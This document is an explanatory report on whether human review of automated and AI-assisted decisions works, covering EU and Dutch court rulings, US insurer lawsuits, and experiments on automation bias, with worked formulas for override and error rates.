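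The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers replace. As DLA Piper point out, a rate close to zero may mean that the system performs very well or that people rely on it too much. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly replace. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

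In the benefits agency's original month, 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong, caseworkers caught 60 per cent of those, and they wrongly replaced about 1 per cent of the correct ones. That gives an override rate of 4 per cent, or 400 files in 10,000.

Suppose an inspector finds that caseworkers overrode 50 of the software's 10,000 recommendations in a month, all with good reason. The override rate is 0.5 per cent whether the software made 50 mistakes and the caseworkers caught them all, or it made 500 and they missed 450. An audit could distinguish the two cases by having experts decide 400 randomly chosen files afresh. They would expect to find about two wrong recommendations in the first case and about 20 in the second. It would also help to plant errors in the recommendations and count how many the caseworkers catch.

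A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. It may come from a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing screen. Caseworkers told to override 5 per cent of recommendations could meet the target by picking files at random. In the worst case, all 500 overrides would fall on correct recommendations, and the agency would end the month with 1,000 wrong decisions.

Comparing caseworkers' override rates helps if the agency assigns files at random. When most caseworkers override about 4 per cent of decisions and one has overridden none of her last 1,000, luck is not a plausible explanation. The comparison won't expose a weakness they all share, though.

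Training certificates and job descriptions show that the organisation prepared its reviewers and gave them formal power to override the system. Whether they can use that power depends on how much effort an override takes and whether they are penalised for it. DLA Piper describe workplaces where disagreeing with the system takes more justification than agreeing. In high-volume work, that imbalance can turn a tool meant to support decisions into one that makes them. An inspector could ask whether an override requires an extra form or a manager's signature, and whether it counts against the caseworker's daily target. The EDPS suggests, as practical advice rather than legal interpretation, that deployers should presume a system is acting automatically where people rely heavily on its recommendations.

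The information on the reviewer's screen limits what she can find. Evidence that she could not open an applicant's payslip shows that she didn't check it. An access log showing that she opened it is weaker evidence that she did, because the log cannot record whether she compared the figures.

Written reasons are most persuasive when they mention something the software did not supply, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Identical sentences in hundreds of files suggest a template, although routine cases can legitimately share wording. An inspector also needs to know who wrote the reasons and when, because a language model can produce a fluent, specific justification for almost any recommendation in seconds, and a manager can ask for reasons after a complaint arrives.

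### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), found that an automated decision had been made before the step where a bank employee appeared to decide by reading a credit score and signing a refusal. Lawyers usually call the judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected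 her complaint in 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. It readily found that the "solely" requirement was met, because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To decide whether the effects were significant enough, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Because the bank drew strongly on the score, producing the score counted as a decision.

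Another reason the CJEU treated the score as the decision was to make the company that could explain it responsible for doing so. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank generally would not have had the information to give one.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law provided an exception. PPC Land's trade-press article *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists later decisions on credit scoring. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain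 individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not a person such as the benefits applicant invokes it. This removes the doubt that Bygrave had raised about the old directive. The court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the result. Article 22 does not spell out these rights for decisions authorised by law, so the ruling considerably strengthens the position of someone whose claim a public body refuses automatically.

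Nobody in the case measured how carefully bank employees reviewed applications. Employees who studied every file and agreed with SCHUFA because its scores were good would have produced the same pattern of refusals as employees who followed the scores without checking. The CJEU did not need to determine which had happened, because its test was how much the score affected the applicant. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that the CJEU took its description of the banks' practice from the Wiesbaden court. A scoring company with evidence that its clients often depart from its scores might therefore get a different result.

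It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within one organisation. The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved and that the lender could not supply the explanation. The benefits agency both runs its software and decides the claims, so it could argue that the caseworker makes the only decision. An applicant could reply that the recommendation settles her claim as firmly as the score settled OQ's loan.

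### The Uber drivers and the two reviewers

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to assess a review that a company said its employees had carried out. It issued three linked judgments on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. The two had to agree, according to *March 2021*, a case note on the first-instance judgment by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour-market information.

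On paper, this procedure is demanding. The first court accepted it, but the appeal court did not. The appeal court found that Uber had decided to close three of the accounts solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted those drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków risk team had called after a temporary block and then judged on the basis of the conversation. The court concluded that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court Chambers.

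The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The judges found that Uber had failed to show any real human influence. They did not calculate how long the Kraków team spent on a file or how often it overruled the software. Their finding is weaker than a finding that Uber's employees ignored the evidence, but it still helps the people affected. A refused applicant can rarely prove what happened on a caseworker's screen, and this ruling put the burden of explanation on the organisation that held the records. The SCHUFA judgment similarly reaffirmed that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance with data protection principles.

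An interview is good evidence of human involvement because it is hard to invent afterwards and gives the affected person a hearing. It doesn't guarantee careful review, since an interviewer can listen politely and then simply confirm the software's finding. A reviewer who never contacts the person might still study the trip records and find a faulty location signal.

The finding also determined who could get an explanation, because the court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. According to BDK Advokati, Uber had wrongly refused this information to the three drivers, but the fourth had not shown a wrongful refusal. The drivers also won access to the data and profiling behind Uber's and Ola's "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*.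 Despite that title, the rulings concerned data rights, not employment status. The companies' trade-secret argument failed. Eurofound, an EU agency, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023 in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when more than 170 drivers complained to the French authority, CNIL, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The AP took the lead because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

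The AP found that Uber had suspended drivers automatically when its systems suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others because of low customer ratings. It classed these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". It separately found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. PPC Land reports that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two infringements.

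Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It called the fine disproportionate, saying that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. Uber has appealed. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has stopped, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen.

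The fine gives little guidance on how good a review must be, because the AP found no review to assess. A company worried about a similar penalty might have a clerk sign off on the software's decisions about drivers. The AP's guidance says a token reviewer is not enough, but it is harder to prove that a clerk never really considers the cases than to prove that nobody reviews them.

### The lawsuits against American health insurers

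Two American lawsuits raise this question. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that the health insurer Cigna used to compare a patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment on the bill and flag mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to the report, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

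Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California that July. They allege that the insurer let software make decisions that its plans and state law reserved for doctors. Cigna says the system simply speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit and let others continue.

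If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' records. But the figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spent an hour on the file might reach the same result. The patients' strongest complaint is therefore that Cigna promised them a doctor's judgement and didn't provide it. They can make that complaint without proving an error rate.

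In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients were covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates to end payment for nursing care against the advice of patients' doctors, and that 90 per cent of these denials were wrong. They base that figure on denials that were reversed on appeal, and patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

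In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue because they depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judges in this case and the Cigna case decided only which allegations could go forward, not whether the insurers' reviewers had done their job.

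### Who can enforce the rules?

In the EU, national data protection authorities can investigate a breach of Article 22 and fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so its maximum fine was about €1.78 billion, and it was fined 46 per cent of that. People can also go to court themselves, as the Amsterdam drivers did, and claim compensation. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action against Uber.

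Britain's Information Commissioner has similar powers, with a limit of £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover. Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, national authorities will be able to fine organisations up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaching them, including the duties on oversight. California's privacy agency and its attorney general can seek penalties of a few thousand dollars per violation, so the total is large only when a business has treated thousands of people unlawfully.

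These maximums don't show how likely a penalty is. Dutch authorities imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EU statistics cited by PPC Land. An AP survey from April 2026 found that almost two-fifths of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in, which makes them unlikely to complain if an organisation refuses. Appeals also delay or reduce many penalties. An analysis published in May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

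In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it.

A court order is holding up enforcement of Colorado's AI legislation. The US Department of Justice joined a federal lawsuit against the state's original AI law in April 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement action under either that law or the statute that replaced it in May. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its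 final regulations, which the state was still preparing when it scheduled a public hearing for 26 October 2026.

Suppose Colorado adopts the regulations on 15 December 2026. The plaintiff would have until 12 January 2027 to file. If the court ruled on 1 March, the order would cover violations up to 15 March. A lender that refused someone a human review in February would be breaking a statute in force since 1 January. The attorney general could not open a case about it then and, on this wording, still could not do so after enforcement began. The order does not invalidate the statute, so deployers still have to follow it.

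Memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements for US federal agencies' use of AI but creates no outside regulator or fines. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive those requirements, and the public depends mainly on the inventories that agencies publish of their own AI uses. An inventory entry can confirm that an agency claims to have human oversight, but testing that claim would require caseloads, override rates and audit results. A waiver identifies a requirement that the agency isn't meeting, but if there is no waiver, the agency may comply fully or nobody may have checked.

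### How often has anyone judged the quality of review?

The Amsterdam appeal is the clearest example of a court examining a company's claimed human review and finding it inadequate. The case covered three drivers, and the judges relied more on the lack of evidence from Uber than on any measurement of the reviewers' work. The other European decisions mostly concerned how much weight a score carried, the absence of any human involvement, or missing information and explanations.

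One reason is that some breaches are much easier to see from outside. An applicant knows whether she received an explanation, and an authority can find out whether any employee handled her case. Showing that the employee handled it badly requires the time logs, the screens the employee used and a sample of files that experts have decided again, and the organisation under suspicion usually holds all of these. The American insurance cases could bring such records before a court if they reach trial. Neither SCHUFA nor the Amsterdam rulings set a minimum time per case or an expected override rate, so an agency that gives its caseworkers a minute per file has no figure to compare that with.

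## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Courts and regulators have mostly looked for evidence that a person reviewed a case, while researchers have studied whether reviewers notice when an AI system is wrong, often by planting errors for them to find.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies, argues that lawmakers assume people can oversee AI decisions effectively, an ability people have rarely shown in research. He also argues that requiring oversight is harmful because it makes officials and the public comfortable with systems they should question.

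Some of his evidence concerns people who trust a machine too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

People also reject advice they should have taken. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them before trial. They often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. In experiments, advice from predictive algorithms could make people's predictions more accurate overall, but people typically overrode it in the wrong cases.

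Green doubts that the usual conditions for "meaningful" review would help much. In some experiments, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A score can also change a decision even when nobody defers to it. When judges, law students and members of the public saw risk scores in simulated cases, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

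The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about facial recognition. A face match is either right or wrong. When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have fled or offended, and the judge may have had a good reason that wasn't reflected in the score. The different treatment of Black and white defendants is more worrying, since such reasons probably don't explain all of it.

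Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight can legitimise a flawed tool. In that 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court was concerned about errors and bias in such scores, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. Green finds this incoherent, because judges have no reason to consult the score if they may use it only to support a sentence they would have given anyway. But the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and it will then also change some when it is wrong.

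Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but when critics objected, it described the output as only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

Some psychological research supports the worry that human oversight gives false comfort. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that a growing number of studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part. Even a purely symbolic role can have this effect. These findings concern public trust and don't establish that any agency bought a system it would otherwise have rejected.

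One reply to Green is that some decisions need a person whatever the experiments find. The Berlin research institute HIIG studied credit lending and concluded that it cannot do without human judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. Green could accept this, since he also thinks individual justice requires human judgement. He objects to using a person as the remedy for a bad algorithm. He says that if officials don't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is sound advice for a tool that is wrong a third of the time, but it is less helpful for one that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, because nobody can expect perfection and somebody still has to find the remaining errors.

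### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the largest experiment on this kind of oversight. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. They then trained models to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to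 a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the generic system's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They paid the human resources professionals according to how many sums a chosen applicant had completed, and the banking professionals according to how much a chosen borrower had repaid.

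Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without either system somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Still, a slight influence across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the overall result for women,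 and an inspector who checked only the override rate would have missed the reversal.

The professionals also had a financial reason to discriminate. The generic models were correct about 91 or 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair models, so recruiters who wanted the candidate who was best at addition had reason to follow the biased grades. In later interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. Real recruiters with hiring targets might well have the same incentive.

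The experiment doesn't provide a catch rate, because the researchers measured patterns across many choices and did not label particular recommendations as wrong. Counting errors would have required an agreed answer about whom each recruiter should have hired. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this difficulty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) when they ask whether the person overseeing a hiring system must accept the provider's idea of fairness. If that is open to dispute, it is much harder to tell whether automation bias distorted the result.

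The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for reviewers in the position of these participants, who saw only six facts about each applicant and could not telephone a referee or read a covering letter. The researchers had deliberately given the models no information that the professionals lacked. The professionals saw the same facts that the generic models used, and the only facts they had that the fair models did not use were gender and nationality.

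### Planted errors in medicine

Medical experiments offer clearer answers, since specialists can usually agree on what a scan shows. The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). According to TechTarget's account of the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such findings. Beside each image they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

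When the AI's suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct category about four times in five. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 19.8 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the very experienced 45.5 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. These percentages are roughly the share of AI errors each group caught, so even the very experienced missed more than half. The least experienced were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high and had less confidence in their own ratings.

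The radiologists gave the wrong category to about one image in five even when the computer's suggestion was right, so they would presumably have misread some of the images with wrong suggestions even without the computer. Comparing their results on right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how many. The figure for very experienced readers is also based on only five people, compared with 11 in each of the other groups, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

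After 2023, attention shifted to software that writes text. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave practising primary-care doctors a set of patient messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in some of the drafts. The doctors missed most of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small and used few planted errors and a simulated inbox, so it can't provide a dependable catch rate for doctors in general. But the participants were qualified to recognise the errors, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain why they missed them.

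Review of other medical text has gone much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. A reviewer who remembers the conversation or can replay it can check the note against it, and a misheard word often makes a sentence absurd. Omissions are harder to find because a note can read well with something missing.

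### Are people and AI better together?

False overrides can outweigh the errors that reviewers catch, so researchers also measure the net effect. They compare a person working with an AI system to the person alone and the system alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, humans and AI together performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the better performer on tasks that involved making decisions, and its results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decision tasks. It outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI alone, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

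Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In a follow-up on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, the same researchers collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026). People with AI performed clearly better than people alone, by 0.53 on the same scale. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

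People reviewing AI recommendations can be more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 80 per cent of applications correctly, the software alone decides 90 per cent correctly, and together they reach 86 per cent. A manager who compares the new arrangement with last year's caseworkers will see an improvement. But if the software could have run alone, adding the caseworkers lowered accuracy, because they introduced more errors than they corrected.

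In-Mind poses a similar puzzle about how doctors who are right in 80 per cent of cases would know when to overrule an imaginary medical system that is right in 90 per cent. A lot depends on whether the doctors and the system make mistakes on the same patients. A doctor who finds different cases difficult could correct much of what the system gets wrong, even though her overall record is worse, but she will be little help if the same blurred scans mislead them both.

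The 2026 analysis gives some support to this idea. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output. This fits poorly with Green's view of explanations, although people could gain more from AI and still miss its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

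The averages warrant some caution because results varied enormously between experiments, and only a small share of the experiments tested AI alone. AI agents also carried out most of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and used a second AI agent for a larger check, but that agent could have made the same mistakes as the first.

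### The child-welfare screeners who disagreed

Green himself notes an important piece of contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of items of administrative data into one risk score, and its guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

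For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Although nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, they were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

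The workers had good information for spotting a wrong score. They had heard what the caller said, and they could look through the family's records, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. If a caller described a hungry toddler left alone overnight and the screen showed a low score, the worker could see that something was wrong without understanding the software.

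The study took place in a working office with real families, which makes its finding more valuable than another simulation. But the researchers defined an error as a gap between the displayed score and a corrected one, and the corrected score was still only a prediction. The study therefore shows that the workers resisted miscalculated scores, but not how often they spotted a child in danger whom a properly working tool had rated as safe.

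A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) adds that after the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the families it investigated went on to receive services. The summary cites this as evidence that workers and the tool together did better than either alone. The comparison supports only the claim that workers did better with the tool than without it, because the county never let the tool decide by itself. Other changes in the office could also have contributed to the increase.

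### When AI helps the reviewer

Another kind of encouraging evidence comes from the Los Angeles County court. When a person doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company that sued can ask for a default judgment, in which the court rules without hearing the other side. Court staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year and have about four minutes to check each file, which averages about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

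*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 of these cases, all of which the court had granted. In 4 per cent, a defect such as a late claim should have ruled out any judgment. In 10 per cent the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32 per cent the company should have corrected its paperwork first. No AI had recommended these judgments, which shows that human reviewers also miss many errors when a human lawyer has filled in the forms.

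The team then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. For each requirement, it indicates whether the file complies, with a short explanation and links to the passages it relies on. A program checks that every quoted passage appears in the file. To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Students had the assistant in half of the design and worked with only the same files and checklist in the other half.

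Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26 per cent less time. They gained most where the answer was hard to find in a long file. For example, accuracy rose from 86 to 95 per cent on whether the evidence supported the balance claimed. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of 18 requests that asked for too much money, while students working alone rejected 11 of 18. The improvement was smaller for defects that should have ended the case, from 8 of 11 to 9 of 11, and could easily be due to chance.

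These numbers don't measure whether caseworkers catch their software's errors. In Los Angeles, the students checked a debt company's request with an AI's help, so the natural comparison is with a reviewer who has no help. At the benefits agency, the AI makes the recommendation and the caseworker looks for its faults, so the natural comparison is with the software alone. An assistant could raise the students' accuracy by 5 points even if they never corrected any of its mistakes, as long as it was right more often than they were.

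The distinction is imperfect because the assistant also recommends an answer, and students can defer to it. Worledge and colleagues found that when the assistant was wrong, students using it still gave the right answer in most cases. On some requirements, though, they accepted a wrong answer in a few cases that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone. This runs against the average in the meta-analyses, but the researchers could not rule out chance.

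### What helps reviewers notice a mistake?

The clearest difference between the good results and the bad ones is whether the reviewers had independent information. The Allegheny workers had the phone call and the Los Angeles students had the original filings, but the recruiters in the European experiment had only the facts that the software had already graded. A caseworker at the benefits agency who sees the income figure but not the payslip is in the same position as the recruiters, however conscientious she is.

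Expertise helps to a degree. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as beginners, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people hired through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants. But the doctors who sent faulty messages were experts too, and an expert who would know the right answer if asked may not stop to check whether a fluent paragraph is right.

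Heavy workloads probably make reviewers miss more errors, though none of these studies changed the workload alone. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles files spent 14 minutes on each, while the court's staff had four. Busy professionals also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing an automated test as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but a program can pass its tests and still be broken. The developers were experienced users, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, the authors' own company. The study did not measure how many faults they missed.

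The frequency of errors also affects whether reviewers catch them. A caseworker who has seen 300 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. According to In-Mind, people find it harder to separate accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better system's errors, but the agency could still end up with fewer wrong decisions because the system makes fewer errors.

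Finally, some errors are easier to notice than others. The Allegheny fault could produce a score that clashed with a frightening phone call, and a payslip misread by a factor of five is obvious to anyone who has the payslip open. But when an AI-drafted reply leaves out a warning about a medicine, nothing in the text looks wrong to the doctor. Reviewers in the successful studies tended to have several of these advantages together, so we can't tell from the evidence how much each contributes.

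### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments can make reviewers look worse than they are. Participants can't call a colleague, they don't know the applicants, and a mistake costs them a few euros at most. Professionals at work can also ignore a tool they don't find useful. In a 16-week Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and used the AI's draft as a starting point for 58 per cent of them. Only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. The 75 health workers in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of a large New York health system, used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Errors in unused drafts can't reach patients, but neither study counted the errors in the drafts that clinicians did use, so these results don't contradict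 the finding that doctors miss planted errors.

Other differences make reviewers perform better in experiments than they would at work. Participants know they are being watched, and they work for an afternoon, not for months. The Los Angeles students had a checklist and up to 10 minutes per case, and even without AI they rejected most of the seriously defective requests. The court had granted all of the audited cases. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the students and the court's staff, because the researchers picked half of their sample from cases already granted, but the staff clearly had less time and no standard checklist.

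Experimenters also have to plant many more errors than a good system would make. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a radiologist who reads 50 images will probably see no errors, so the researchers can't measure her catch rate. But a participant who notices two absurd suggestions in the first hour may become suspicious of the rest, while a caseworker could go weeks without seeing one. Catch rates may therefore be higher in the laboratory than in an office with the same people and software.

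There is also little evidence about the decisions that carry the heaviest legal duties. Radiologists, doctors and law students have taken part in studies with known errors, but none of the experiments described here had benefits caseworkers or loan officers review real files for months with a current AI system. The 45.5 per cent that five radiologists achieved on mammograms is no guide to how many misread payslips the agency's caseworkers would find.

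## What makes human review more effective?

Whether review improves accuracy depends on the three quantities that determine the override rate: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override (*f*). After review:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. Review therefore reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

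In the benefits agency, 500 of the month's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Suppose the caseworkers catch 40 per cent of them and wrongly override 3 per cent of the correct ones. They fix 200 errors but introduce 285, leaving 585 wrong decisions, which is 85 more than without review. If they wrongly override only 1 per cent, they introduce 95 errors and the total falls to 395. The break-even rate for wrongful overrides is about 2.1 per cent. At ten minutes a case, the review takes about 1,667 hours a month whether it helps or not. These figures are illustrative, and a real agency would have to measure its own.

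Reducing total errors through human review gets harder as the system improves. At an error rate of 5 per cent, there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if caseworkers are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At 1 per cent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Caseworkers who correct 40 per cent of errors and spoil 1 per cent of correct outputs would reduce total errors at the 5 per cent rate, but at the 1 per cent rate they would turn 100 errors into 159.

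*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts who checked its output disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments. At those rates, overriding the system whenever they disagreed would have reduced errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time. But the experts often recognised a bad assessment without changing their own rating, so disagreement is only a rough guide to what they would have overridden.

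### Why checking may decline as the system improves

The calculation above keeps the catch rate steady while the system gets better, which is probably too generous. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible, counting both the minutes she spends checking and the later cost of any error she misses. The longer she looks, the likelier she is to find an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Her best checking time is:

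checking time = *k* × ln(*e* / *t*), where *t* = *k* / (*L* − *R*)

Here *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, *R* the minutes it takes to repair one, and *L* the minutes she loses later if she misses it. The threshold *t* is the error rate below which checking isn't worth her time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out later if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she should check each draft for about nine minutes. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, she should spend about 50 seconds.

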